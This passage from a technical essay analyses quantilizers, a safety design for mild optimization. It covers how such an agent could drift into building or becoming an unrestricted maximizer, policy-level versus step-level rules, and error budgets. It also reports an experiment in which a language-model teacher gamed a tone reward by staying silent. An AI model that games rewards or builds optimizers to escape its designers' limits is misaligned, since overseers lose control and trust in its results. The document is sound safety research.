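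Suppose $\nu$ is evenly split between keeping and changing the rule, and the 0.5-quantilizer's successor will face the hundred actions, where action 100 hides a cost of 0.5. A successor that quantilizes takes action 100 with probability 0.02, for an average hidden cost of 0.01, while one that maximizes incurs the full 0.5. The average hidden cost under $\nu$ is therefore 0.255. The guarantee allows the quantilizer up to twice that, or 0.51, and the actual figure is 0.50. The guarantee holds but gives almost no protection, because $\nu$ already assigns half its probability to the dangerous, maximizing successor.

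Gillen's argument limits only the chance of building a *harmful* optimizer, but under Gillen's definition of stability, building a harmless one is also a failure if it doesn't randomize. In the delivery example, suppose 30% of the policies write a scheduling program, and these programs do exactly what the company wants. Their hidden cost is zero, so they use none of the budget. These policies also rank highest, so a 0.1-quantilizer writes such a program every time. The agent keeps its guarantee but is unstable by Gillen's definition. This may not matter to a designer who cares only about harm.

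The more serious difficulty is assuming the error budget. Gillen raises this too, saying that most of the difficulty of reflective stability is hidden in the budget and that simply assuming it seems wrong. Since hidden cost includes everything an optimizer later does, a distribution can be harmless in nearly all of its direct effects and still exceed the budget. If one policy in a thousand builds an optimizer that does damage worth 1,000 on the same scale, the average gap is at least 1. A 0.1-quantilizer's guarantee then allows an average loss of 10, while stated utility in the example ranges only from 0.01 to 1.

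Testing is an impractical way to measure the error, which leaves designers with arguments about what a given distribution is likely to contain. One suggestion is to let $\nu$ be the behaviour of some agent known to be acceptably safe. Gillen replies that learning this would require running that agent many times, which means sampling its most dangerous behaviours along with the rest. To be 95% confident that disasters happen less than once in a million runs, a tester needs about three million runs without a disaster, and in each run the sampled policy must be free to build whatever it would build in actual use.

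### What a broad distribution contains

Demski and Garrabrant ask where trusted distributions are supposed to come from. A distribution could cover a very wide range of policies and rely on the error budget to keep the bad ones rare. Gillen prefers this to a short list of approved behaviours, which would restrict the agent's capabilities too much, but doubts that simple distributions of this kind can meet a tight budget. These distributions don't clearly separate policies that create optimizers from other policies, so policies that create optimizers account for most of the probability at the top of the ranking.

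For example, one common broad distribution treats every policy as a computer program and gives a program of $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$. Suppose that a successful step-by-step plan for a difficult task takes 1,000 bits to write, while a program that searches for a good plan and carries it out takes 200. The search program is then $2^{800}$ times as likely as that plan. More than $2^{800}$ successful plans of the same length would together outweigh the search program, but a task is difficult largely because few plans succeed at it, so the search program has a good chance of dominating.

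Counting in bits also leads to a more sweeping criticism, that a quantilizer is roughly a maximizer limited to plans $\log_2(1/q)$ bits long. This limit is about 7 bits for $q = 0.01$ and about 40 bits when $q$ is one in a trillion. The argument compares how well the two agents score, and it runs in both directions:

- Take the best plan that can be written in $n$ bits. Under the weighting by length, its probability is at least $2^{-(n+k)}$, where $k$ is a constant that depends on the programming language. If $q$ is no larger than this, the plan fills the top fraction by itself unless better plans push it out. Either way, the quantilizer does at least as well as the maximizer limited to $n$ bits.
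- Use a fixed pseudorandom generator to list plans drawn from $\nu$. About one in every $1/q$ of them belongs to the top fraction $q$, so the first one that does will appear somewhere around position $1/q$. Writing down that position takes about $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. The instruction "run the generator and follow the plan at this position" is therefore a short description of a plan that the quantilizer might have chosen, and a maximizer that can afford the description, including the generator, does at least as well as that plan.

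The critic's conclusion that anyone who has given up on making a powerful AI safe by restricting its outputs should give up on quantilizers too seems too quick. The constants matter at the values of $q$ that designers would like to use, because a constant of 20 bits changes the matching $q$ by a factor of about a million, far more than the 7 bits do. The equivalence also requires a base distribution broad enough to include short programs for almost anything. Where it holds, the equivalence is partly good news for the maximizer with the bit limit, because it provides a guarantee of the same form as the quantilizer's. A plan of $n$ bits has a probability of at least $2^{-(n+k)}$ under $\nu$, so its hidden cost is at most $2^{n+k}$ times the average.

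*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) supports the idea that a limit of the right size is useful. The paper studies agents that maximize an imperfect reward defined over outcomes. It gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent provably brings about a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Under those conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. In one example, a software agent maintains the code for an electricity grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle to produce a change anyone would accept, let alone a harmful one.

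Random behaviour is safe in that example because it hardly ever produces anything that works, including working optimizers. Its $m$ is tiny, but it would make a poor base distribution because its chance of doing the job is also tiny. The limit on capability also helps only while it lasts, which depends on how many bits it takes to get around it.

That question is the $m/q$ limit expressed in bits. Selecting a plan with a probability of 0.00001 takes about 16.6 bits, and a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ can supply about 6.6. The 10-bit shortfall gives a limit of $2^{-10}$, or about one in a thousand, as before. The number of bits needed to get a maximizer depends heavily on the agent's surroundings. On a bare machine, the agent would have to write one from scratch, which might take thousands of bits, but with an optimization library installed, it could call one with a short command. An agent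 with the same $q$ could therefore keep its rule on the first machine and lose it on the second.

### What people do

Taylor suggested basing $\nu$ on human behaviour, which avoids the strange short programs. This also seems to rule out self-modification in the narrow sense. People aren't quantilizers and can't edit themselves into maximizers, so a record of human behaviour wouldn't contain the action "stop being a quantilizer".

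But people do build optimizers. Engineers often use solvers to schedule fleets of trucks, and a data analyst may train a model to maximize some measure of success. Very few people have ever built a quantilizer, so nearly all human plans that build an optimizer leave out the quantilizer's safeguard. Even if half of these plans built quantilizers, the agent would have no reason to prefer them, since they usually score lower on the stated utility.

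How much this matters depends on what the recorded people were doing. Someone who answers customers' letters through a form with a text box and a send button will almost never write an optimizer, while a programmer with a command line might write one every week. Designers can therefore lower $m$ by recording people doing a narrow task through a narrow interface, but the agent can then do only what that interface allows.

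If designers use a model trained to imitate people, another problem is that it has to guess what those people would do in situations its data don't cover. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an ideal imitator can be dangerous as a base for optimization even if the people it imitates are entirely safe.

Their imitator considers every computable hypothesis about how the people behave, and gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. Each hypothesis has a rival in which people behave the same way until some event happens, then follow a nearly optimal policy for $U$. Until the event happens, both hypotheses predict the same behaviour, so no amount of data can separate them. The rival's program needs $\Delta$ more bits to describe the event, the utility function and a search for a policy that reaches a target score, so the imitator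 gives it at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's weight. When the event occurs, about that share of the imitator's predictions is of nearly optimal behaviour, which the real people might never have shown.

Cohen and colleagues state their theorem for agents with a limit on KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the agent's probability for what it does and the base distribution's. A quantilizer never lets this ratio exceed $1/q$, so its KL divergence is at most $\ln(1/q)$. They describe quantilization as a closely related approach. The danger also applies directly when the agent samples whole policies. If nearly optimal policies have total probability $2^{-\Delta}$ under $\nu$ and $q$ is no larger than that, every policy in the top fraction is nearly optimal, so the agent behaves like a maximizer without changing its program.

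More training data barely helps. As the simplest new events happen, the agent has to wait for a more complex one, so $\Delta$ rises. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, whose developers keep finding new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

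Cohen and colleagues also ran a small experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model now well behind the best. One copy of the model played a student in a written conversation, and an agent built on the same model played the teacher. The agent earned reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as positive in tone. A fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, either 10 or 20 nats (units of natural logarithm), limited how far training could move the agent from the original model. They kept three agents for each budget, after discarding one that had learned poorly.

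With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the rating program scored an empty reply as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Starting the silence used most of the 20 nats. After that, the original model gave continued silence a high probability, so keeping it up used almost none. With 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only part of the time. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and judged the original model's teaching better than the 10-nat agents' about 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat agents' 89% of the time.

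A KL budget of 10 nats is the most that a quantilizer with $q$ of about 1/22,000 could use. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the model's training conversations had a teacher who kept answering a student with silence, so the trained imitator evidently made this behaviour more likely than people did. The experiment doesn't show an agent building an optimizer, though. A KL limit is also looser than a quantilizer's cap, because it restricts an average and lets some individual probability ratios go higher. Cohen and colleagues also say they did not confirm their theory's claim that high-scoring policies are simple because they are high-scoring.

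Their proposed remedy is an imitator that is pessimistic about what people would do. It keeps a set of hypotheses that the data still support and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help. With a suitable setting, the set has a high probability of containing the true description of the people. If it does, the imitator is no more likely than they are to take any given action, so it never takes an action that they would never take. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, even approximately.

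For a quantilizer, this would keep $m$ from rising above its true human level, as long as the agent asks for help instead of scaling the remaining probabilities up to 1. It would not address the optimizers that people actually build.

### Taking the optimizers out

Designers could try to delete the rule-changing plans from $\nu$, since these cause the problem. Suppose that 30% of recorded plans build an optimizer and that a filter catches 99% of these. The ones it misses make up about 0.4% of the remaining plans. A 0.01-quantilizer would still choose one of them up to 43% of the time, and a 0.001-quantilizer might choose one every time. The plans that the filter misses are also the ones whose optimizers are hardest to recognize.

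It is also unclear what the filter should look for. Yudkowsky's example is a thermostat, which does a little optimizing when it pushes part of the world towards a particular temperature. Ordinary programs also have many points where taking the highest-ranked option is as easy as taking a random good one. A filter that removed all of this would remove most useful software, while one that removed only obvious AI systems would leave many ways to maximize.

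Removing optimizers from the base distribution would also make the agent less useful. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), quantilizing significantly reduces performance because it restricts all of the agent's planning and execution, and the safety benefit is unlikely to justify the loss. Without optimizers, performance would fall further, especially on tasks where people rely on them. An agent routing a thousand trucks for a company, for example, would be limited to the methods that dispatchers used before they had solvers.

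## Choosing once and choosing again at every step

Most of the limits so far apply to a single choice. An agent that works at a command line makes thousands of choices, and its designers can apply the quantilizing rule to them in two ways. A policy-level quantilizer samples one complete policy at the start and follows it to the end. A step-level quantilizer applies the rule again at every step, ranking only the actions available at that point. With the same $q$, a step-level quantilizer can turn into a maximizer even when a policy-level one keeps its guarantee.

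### Two digits

Suppose an agent picks a digit from 0 to 9, then picks another, and its stated utility is their sum. All ten digits are equally likely under $\nu$ at each step, so each of the hundred pairs has probability 0.01. Let $q = 0.1$.

The policy-level quantilizer keeps the top ten of the hundred pairs, those that add up to 15 or more. It picks each of them with probability 0.1, ten times the pair's probability under $\nu$. The step-level quantilizer keeps the best one of ten digits at each step, so it always picks 9 and 9, as a maximizer would, even though the agent never changed its program. That pair is then a hundred times as likely as it was under $\nu$.

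Over $T$ steps, policy-level quantilizing can make a sequence of actions at most $1/q$ times as likely as it was under $\nu$. Step-level quantilizing can multiply the probability by $1/q$ at every step, so its cap is $1/q^T$. Even at $q = 0.5$, twenty steps give a cap of about a million, compared with 2 for the policy-level rule.

A step-level agent could keep the lower cap by using a fraction of $q^{1/T}$ at each step. But with a thousand steps and an overall $q$ of 0.1, that fraction is 0.9977, so the agent discards only the worst 0.23% of its options at each step.

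Designers still have reason to want the step-level rule because it gets much more done. If the agent picks a thousand digits instead of two, drawing from $\nu$ gives an average total of 4,500. The policy-level 0.1-quantilizer averages about 4,660, and the step-level agent with the same overall cap averages about 4,510. The ordinary step-level 0.1-quantilizer scores 9,000. On a long task, a policy-level quantilizer therefore either does only slightly better than its base distribution or needs an extremely small $q$.

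### Following the sampled policy

Suppose the pair 9, 9 has a hidden cost of 10 and the other pairs have none. The average hidden cost under $\nu$ is then 0.1, so the guarantee limits a 0.1-quantilizer's average hidden cost to 1.

After a policy-level quantilizer has sampled a pair and picked its first digit, it could pick the pair's second digit, or discard the pair and quantilize again. The first digit is 6, 7, 8 or 9, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, because more of the top ten pairs begin with the higher digits. If the agent quantilizes again, the second digit is always 9.

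| | Follows the sampled pair | Samples a pair, then quantilizes afresh | Quantilizes at both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 9, 9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Multiple of its probability under $\nu$ | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Average stated utility | 16 | 17 | 18 |
| Average hidden cost | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Average true utility | 15 | 13 | 8 |

If the agent judged its later self by the guarantee, it would want that self only to carry out the sampled policy, since quantilizing a second time produces four times the hidden cost that the guarantee allows. If it judged by stated utility alone, it would prefer the second round, but only because quantilizing among ten digits means taking the best one. With a hundred options at the second step, a maximizer would score higher than a quantilizer. Neither standard therefore supports repeating the policy-level rule.

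Some policies in $\nu$ might, however, specify running the quantilizing rule again at the second step, and the guarantee covers these like any others. It does not cover running the rule again when the sampled policy specifies something else.

Other decision rules have a similar problem. *Quantile Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert and Weng, 2016) studies agents that maximize a quantile of their results, such as the median. These agents are not quantilizers, because they look for a single best policy, but their preferences can change partway through a plan. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of reaching a casino and gets nothing otherwise. At the casino it can take \$1 for certain or accept a 60% chance of \$10. At the start, the plan to take the dollar has a median result of \$1, while the plan to gamble pays off only 36% of the time, so its median is zero. Once the agent is at the casino, gambling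 has a median of \$10, so an agent that recalculates will gamble.

Gilbert and Weng list three responses from decision theory. A consequentialist agent recalculates at every step. A resolute agent picks the best policy at the start and never deviates. A sophisticated agent picks a policy at the start that compromises between what looks best now and what will look best later. Gilbert and Weng choose the resolute approach because recalculating can produce a sequence of decisions that is worse than an available alternative. A policy-level quantilizer is also resolute, and it would lose its safety guarantee if it recalculated at every step.

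### Sampling a policy one action at a time

An agent can get the policy-level guarantee without writing out its whole policy in advance. Gillen suggests sampling each action conditional on the earlier ones, using the probabilities that the policy-level quantilizer gives to whole policies. In the digit example, the agent first picks 6, 7, 8 or 9 with the probabilities above. After a 6 it must pick 9, because only 9 brings the total to 15. After a 9 it picks 6, 7, 8 or 9 with equal probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the two steps gives each of the top ten pairs a probability of 0.1, as before.

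Since whole sequences keep their policy-level probabilities, Gillen's limit on the chance of building a harmful optimizer carries over unchanged.

At the second step, the agent keeps 0.1 of the options after a 6 and 0.4 after a 9, so no single fraction describes its behaviour. The threshold stays at 15. A successor that inherits $\nu$, the threshold and a record of earlier choices will therefore continue correctly, while one that inherits $\nu$ and "$q = 0.1$" will set a new threshold and always pick 9.

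The main drawback is the computation. To choose its next action, the agent has to know which complete futures clear the threshold. One method is to draw continuations from $\nu$ until one clears it, take the first action in that continuation, discard the remainder, and repeat this at the next step. After a 6 this takes ten draws on average, and after a 9 it takes 2.5. Each step takes at most $1/q$ draws on average, so a run of $T$ steps takes up to $T/q$. With a thousand steps and a $q$ of one in a million, that is up to a billion simulated futures, not counting the work of finding the threshold.

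Observations make the problem harder, because a policy has to specify a response to everything the agent might see. If the agent sees one of ten signals between its two digits, there are $10^{11}$ possible policies. With a second signal and a third digit, there are $10^{111}$. The threshold also applies to a policy's average score over all the signals, so whether a response belongs in the top fraction depends partly on what the agent would have done after signals it never received.

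Gillen considers this one of the two core difficulties of reflective stability; the other is obtaining the error budget. A realistic agent would need an algorithm that does only about as much work as its next few actions require. A step-level quantilizer can do this, but it loses the policy-level cap.

### When separate choices are safe

Taylor considered a quantilizer that plays several unrelated games. In one example, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 in each of two games and receives that much utility. With $q = 0.125$, quantilizing the pair of games gives a cap of 8, while quantilizing each game separately gives 64.

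The higher cap does no harm if the hidden cost of the whole run is just the sum of a separate cost for each game. In each game, the average cost is at most $1/q$ times what it would be under $\nu$, and adding up the games gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big].$$

So the original guarantee holds for any number of repetitions, as long as the games are separate. If each 9 in the thousand-digit example had a hidden cost of 1, the average total cost would be 100 when drawing from $\nu$ and 1,000 when quantilizing at each step, which is within the tenfold limit. But if an early choice can lead the agent into situations that $\nu$ rarely produces, the average cost there may be much higher.

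Taylor warns that assuming additive costs can be very dangerous, and gives the example of a program that buys or sells one share every minute. Both actions have probability one half under $\nu$. Another computer records each trade as a 0 or a 1, and after a million trades it runs the record as a program, which could be the source code of a hostile AI. Each trade is at most twice as likely as under $\nu$, so someone who assumed additive costs would conclude that the trader was at most twice as costly as random trading. But the probability of the whole sequence could have risen by a factor of $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$.

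Taylor doesn't claim that a quantilizing trader would do this, and suspects that quantilizing each choice separately is usually safe. But an agent that types a successor's code at a keyboard is in much the same position as the trader, except that having a computer run the code is no longer an odd coincidence. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if that counts as "bizarre" under the base distribution. This argument works for a policy-level quantilizer, which ranks and samples whole plans. It may fail for a step-level quantilizer, because each keystroke in the maximizer's code may be ordinary.

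How likely a step-level quantilizer is to write such a program depends partly on how it predicts its own later choices. If it assumes they will be drawn from $\nu$, it expects almost never to finish the program, so the program's value hardly affects how it scores the first keystroke. If it correctly predicts that it will keep quantilizing, it may see that it can finish, and it then ranks the first keystroke higher. The realistic foresight that protected Everitt and colleagues' agents from harmful self-modification therefore makes it easier for a step-level quantilizer to build an optimizer one ordinary action at a time.

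### How long the rule lasts

Even if no sequence of ordinary actions adds up to a maximizer, small risks accumulate. The earlier example of a single choice had rule-changing actions with a total probability of 0.00001 under $\nu$ and $q = 0.01$, which gave at most a 0.001 chance of a rule change. If a step-level quantilizer runs that risk at each of 1,000 independent steps, the probability that its rule is still intact at the end is

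$$(1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

If the agent has a 0.001 risk of dropping its rule at each step, the chance that the rule survives is 0.90 after 100 steps, one half after about 693, and about 0.00005 after 10,000. To have a 99% chance of keeping the rule for 1,000 steps, the agent would need a risk of about 0.00001 per step, a hundred times smaller.

The figure of 0.37 rests on several assumptions:

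- The rule-changing actions rank at the top at every step. If they usually rank lower, the rule lasts longer.
- The risk stays the same. An agent that installs an optimization library on day one may face a higher risk every day afterwards.
- The steps are independent, or 0.001 is the risk at each step given that the rule has survived so far. If 0.001 is only each step's overall risk and the steps are related, the chance of survival could be anywhere from zero to 0.999.
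- Nobody restores the original program. If the designers reinstalled it every 100 steps, the agent would be using its original rule at least 90% of the time, as long as a maximizing successor didn't prevent the reinstallation.

An agent could also last indefinitely if its risk fell quickly enough. The chance of surviving forever is above zero only if the risks at all future steps add up to a finite number, and any constant risk, however small, adds up to infinity.

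Sampling a whole policy at the start does not remove this danger. If each step carries a 0.00001 chance of a rule change under $\nu$, about 1% of thousand-step policies contain one. A policy-level quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ could therefore pick such a policy up to 99.5% of the time, compared with 63% for the step-level agent. The policy-level rule helps when building a maximizer takes several unusual actions in a row. The table gives the highest possible chance of ending up with a maximizer when $q = 0.01$:

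| What it takes to get a maximizer | Under $\nu$ | Policy-level | Step-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action with probability 0.00001, available at each of 1,000 steps | 0.00995 | 0.995 | 0.632 |
| Five actions in a row, each with probability 0.001, one opportunity | $10^{-15}$ | $10^{-13}$ | $10^{-5}$ |
| Five actions in a row, each with probability 0.01, one opportunity | $10^{-10}$ | $10^{-8}$ | 1 |

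Designers should therefore prefer policy-level quantilizing if they expect that the agent must write its successor piece by piece. If a single command is enough, they have to make that command rare under $\nu$, whichever rule they use.

### Limiting the time spent in each state

In *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, Kosoy (2018) completed a version of quantilizing that takes the whole run into account without ranking every policy. It generalizes Taylor's additive case to a Markov decision process, in which the world is always in one of finitely many states and each action leads to the next state with known probabilities. Here the hidden cost depends only on the state, and the total is a sum over time, with later steps counting for less.

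A reference policy $\sigma$ plays the part of the base distribution. Let $Z_\pi(s)$ be the share of its time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, with later steps again counting for less, and let $R$ be the stated reward. If the designers know only that the average hidden cost under $\sigma$ is at most $\varepsilon$, the policy with the best guaranteed result is the one that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] \;-\; \varepsilon \max_s \frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_\sigma(s)}.$$

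Kosoy calls this policy "quantilal". Suppose that $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and the reference policy earns an average reward of 0.5 and spends 1% of its time in a high-reward state. The reference policy's guaranteed result is 0.49. A policy that earns 0.9 by spending 20% of its time in that state has a ratio of 20 and a guaranteed result of 0.70. A policy that earns 1.0 by spending 60% of its time there has a ratio of 60 and a guaranteed result of only 0.40.

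Kosoy proves that if each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, some quantilal policy uses the same rule at every step and depends only on the current state. In general, this policy has to randomize. A computer can find such a policy exactly in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. So an agent can act step by step, with little computation, without its cap compounding.

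But the agent has to keep the policy it computed at the start. In ordinary planning, the best policy doesn't depend on where the agent began, so recalculating later is harmless. Kosoy notes that here it does depend on the starting point, because the worst possible hidden costs depend on the initial state. Suppose the reference policy rarely enters a certain state but usually stays once it is there. From the original starting point, spending a long time in that state gives a high ratio. If the agent recalculates after entering, the reference policy starts there too, so staying no longer gives a high ratio. Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher benefited from the same effect, since continued silence incurred little penalty once it had begun.

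Kosoy's model doesn't include self-modification. Designers could add the agent's current program to the description of the state, so that "a maximizer is running" would be a state. The penalty would then discourage the agent from spending much more time in that state than the reference policy does. But the designers would need to know in advance how the world behaves once a maximizer is running. The trading example would also need a separate state for every possible record of trades, which means more than $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ states, so even an algorithm that is polynomial in the number of states would be impractical.

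### Agents that settle for slightly less than the best

Everitt and colleagues' theorem that self-modification is harmless applies only to agents that begin by choosing optimally. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens to an agent that falls slightly short. Their agent earns between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts each later step by a factor of $\gamma$, so the most it can expect is $1/(1-\gamma)$. At the start, its expected total is within some small amount $d$ of the best possible. They prove that by step $t$, the expected loss from self-modification, measured from that step onward, is at most

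$$\min\left(\frac{d}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The reason is that a loss of $x$ at step $t$ is discounted to $\gamma^{t-1}x$ when valued from the start, so an agent that tolerates a shortfall of $d$ at the first step will tolerate a much larger one later. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $d = 0.1$, the largest shortfall it tolerates is 0.1 at the first step, about 0.29 at step 11 and 2.4 at step 31. From step 45 on, it is 10, everything the agent could have earned.

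Tětek and colleagues also show that the limit is nearly exact. They describe an agent that replaces its policy at every step, with each version choosing the next. The first 44 versions act perfectly, and all later ones take the worst possible action. Judged from the start, the loss is only 0.097, so the first version still counts as nearly optimal.

The growing losses come from imperfect choice, not imperfect knowledge, and a quantilizer chooses imperfectly by design. An agent that always takes the best action according to a slightly wrong utility function loses at most a fixed amount, because its successors keep making the same small error. With an error of 0.01 per step and $\gamma = 0.9$, the loss is at most 0.2 at any time.

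Even so, the theorem does not apply directly to quantilizers. Tětek and colleagues assume that each policy picks a definite action, and they leave random errors to future work. There is also no fixed limit on how far a quantilizer can fall short of the best score. In the two-digit example, it can end up 3 below the best total, and if the pair 9, 9 scored a million, it would still pick that pair only a tenth of the time. Most importantly, the theorem measures losses in the agent's own utility. A quantilizer that became a maximizer would score higher by that measure, so the change would not count as a loss.

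The effect of discounting does carry over. With $\gamma = 0.9$, everything after step 44 is worth less than 0.1 out of a possible 10, so what distant successors do has little effect on how a policy-level quantilizer ranks policies. But unlike Tětek and colleagues' agent, it still has the cap relative to $\nu$, which doesn't weaken with time. If one in 10,000 policies under $\nu$ leads to a maximizer by step 1,000, a policy-level 0.1-quantilizer will pick one of them with probability at most 1 in 1,000.

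## Quantilizing as the best response to a corrupted utility function

The argument for becoming a maximizer depends on the stated utility $U$ being correct, in which case randomizing looks like a pure loss. If the agent instead regards $U$ as a corrupted copy of its true utility function and doesn't know where the errors are, a maximizing successor looks risky, because it would commit to one action whose score might be wrong. Under one particular assumption about the errors, quantilizing is the best the agent can do, and the agent ranks a quantilizing successor above a maximizing one.

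Taylor derived the single-choice version in January 2016. Diffractor, a pseudonymous researcher, later made it part of a wider theory and added a theorem about agents that act over time. The derivations are in *Infrafunctions Proofs*.

### Scoring by the worst case

Under an ordinary utility function, choosing randomly among actions never has a higher expected utility than taking the best of them. An infrafunction replaces the single utility function with a set. To score a distribution over actions, the agent calculates the distribution's expected utility under every function in the set and takes the lowest.

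For example, a cook has to serve one dish to a guest who likes either only fish or only meat. The set contains two utility functions, one for each kind of guest. Serving fish is worth 1 under one function and 0 under the other, so it scores 0, and so does serving meat. Tossing a coin to choose the dish is worth 0.5 under both functions, so it scores 0.5, which is higher than the score for always serving fish or always serving meat.

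A score that takes the worst case over a set of utility functions is concave, meaning that a mixture of two distributions never scores below the corresponding average of their scores. *Infrafunctions Proofs* also shows the converse, that any concave score on distributions is the worst case over some set of utility functions, given a mild continuity condition. A designer who rewards randomizing through a concave score has therefore chosen such a set, perhaps without knowing what is in it.

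For quantilizing, the set contains every utility function $V$ that is close enough to $U$ on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\,|U - V| \le \varepsilon.$$

This inequality is the error budget again, now as the agent's only belief about its true utility function.

Imagine an adversary who picks $V$ after seeing the agent's distribution $\mu$. Lowering the utility of action $a$ by an amount $c$ uses $\nu(a)\,c$ of the budget and costs the agent $\mu(a)\,c$ on average. The adversary gets the most damage for the budget where the ratio $\mu(a)/\nu(a)$ is highest, and puts the whole error there. The worst case is therefore

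$$\min_V \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[V] = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[U] - \varepsilon \max_a \frac{\mu(a)}{\nu(a)}.$$

If the agent might take an action that $\nu$ never produces, the adversary can make that action arbitrarily bad without breaking its constraint, so the score is minus infinity.

Taylor proved that the $q$-quantilizer has the highest expected stated utility among all distributions whose largest ratio to the base distribution is $1/q$. The agent therefore only has to choose the $q$ that maximizes $\mathbb{E}_{Q}[U] - \varepsilon/q$.

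The budget limits the average size of the gap between $U$ and $V$, so hidden benefits count against it as well as hidden costs. Carey's version of the problem limits only the average gap, so hidden benefits could cancel hidden costs and ruin the guarantee. In the earlier example, each of the top ten actions hid a cost of 0.9 and the other ninety were better than they looked by 0.1. The average gap was zero, but its average size was 0.18. With a budget of 0.18, the guarantee allows a 0.1-quantilizer to lose up to 1.8, and the actual loss was 0.9. Limiting the average size is a stricter assumption, since one action that is much better than it looks can exceed the budget.

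### The agent's view of a maximizing successor

In the example of a hundred actions, an error of 0.5 on action 100 amounts to an average of 0.005 under $\nu$. With $\varepsilon = 0.005$, the possible fractions score as follows:

| Fraction $q$ | Average stated utility | Penalty $\varepsilon/q$ | Guaranteed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (the maximizer) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
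| 0.1 | 0.955 | 0.05 | 0.905 |
| 0.2 | 0.905 | 0.025 | 0.88 |
| 1 (a plain draw from $\nu$) | 0.505 | 0.005 | 0.50 |

No distribution achieves more than 0.905. An agent that judges its successors this way values "keep quantilizing" at 0.905 and "become a maximizer" at 0.50, so it prefers to stay as it is. It also ranks itself above the other successors considered earlier, the closest of which is best-of-10, at 0.866.

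Utility functions do push agents towards deterministic choice in general, but that doesn't apply here because this agent's goal is not a single utility function.

The guaranteed score also marks where the agent draws the line. It keeps the actions whose stated utility is above 0.905, which are actions 91 to 100. An action below that line would reduce the average by more than it reduced the penalty. So the agent can find its cutoff $b$ by solving

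$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[\max(U - b,\, 0)\big] = \varepsilon,$$

and $b$ is then both the cutoff and the score it can guarantee.

### A fraction that moves

Taylor's original quantilizer has a fixed $q$, whereas here $q$ depends on $U$, $\nu$ and $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ rises to 0.02, $q$ rises to 0.2. If $\varepsilon$ falls below 0.0001, the agent always takes action 100. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.495 or more, the agent draws from $\nu$, and above 0.505 the guaranteed value of doing so is negative. Taylor's version of the problem also lets the agent do nothing, which is worth zero, and the agent would choose that when $\varepsilon$ is above 0.505.

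A change in stated utility can have the same effect. Suppose action 100's stated utility rises from 1 to 1.5 and nothing else changes. A quantilizer with $q$ fixed at 0.1 still takes it a tenth of the time, because only its rank matters. The agent with the error budget now takes it every time, because the error on that action can be at most $0.005/0.01 = 0.5$. Its true utility is therefore at least 1, which is higher than any other action's stated utility.

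That reasoning is correct if the budget is correct. But a bug in the scoring would also produce an unusually high score, and a designer might well take such a score as a sign that the budget was wrong. The agent can't draw that conclusion, because the budget is the one thing it is sure of. A fixed $q$ gives more protection here, but an agent with this infrafunction would not want to keep it. It would replace the instruction "use $q = 0.1$" with "use whatever fraction is best for the current $U$, $\nu$ and $\varepsilon$".

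### Other ways to measure the error

The average is only one way to measure how far apart two utility functions are. Diffractor's main extension covers a family of measures, one for each number $p$ from 1 upwards. The agent believes that

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\,|U - V|^p\big)^{1/p} \le \varepsilon.$$

Higher values of $p$ give more weight to large errors. At $p = 1$ the left side is the average error, at $p = 2$ it is the root-mean-square error, and as $p$ goes to infinity it becomes the largest error anywhere that $\nu$ reaches. The worst-case score of a distribution $\mu$ is

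$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[U] - \varepsilon \left(\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\left[\left(\frac{\mu}{\nu}\right)^{p'}\right]\right)^{1/p'}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{p'} = 1,$$

and the distribution that maximizes it has the form

$$\mu(a) \;\propto\; \nu(a)\,\max\big(U(a) - b,\, 0\big)^{p-1}$$

for some cutoff $b$. The formula for the score follows from Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the average of a product. For the form of the best distribution, Diffractor offers an argument only at "a physics level of rigor". If moving a sliver of probability from one action to another raised the score, the distribution wasn't the best one, so at the optimum every action in use must give the same return at the margin.

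With $\varepsilon = 0.005$ throughout, the hundred actions give:

| $p$ | What $\varepsilon$ limits | Best distribution | Probability of action 100 | Guaranteed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average error | Actions 91 to 100, equally likely | 0.10 | 0.905 |
| 2 | Root-mean-square error | Actions 97 to 100, higher scores more likely | 0.42 | 0.963 |
| Infinity | Largest error | Action 100 only | 1.00 | 0.995 |

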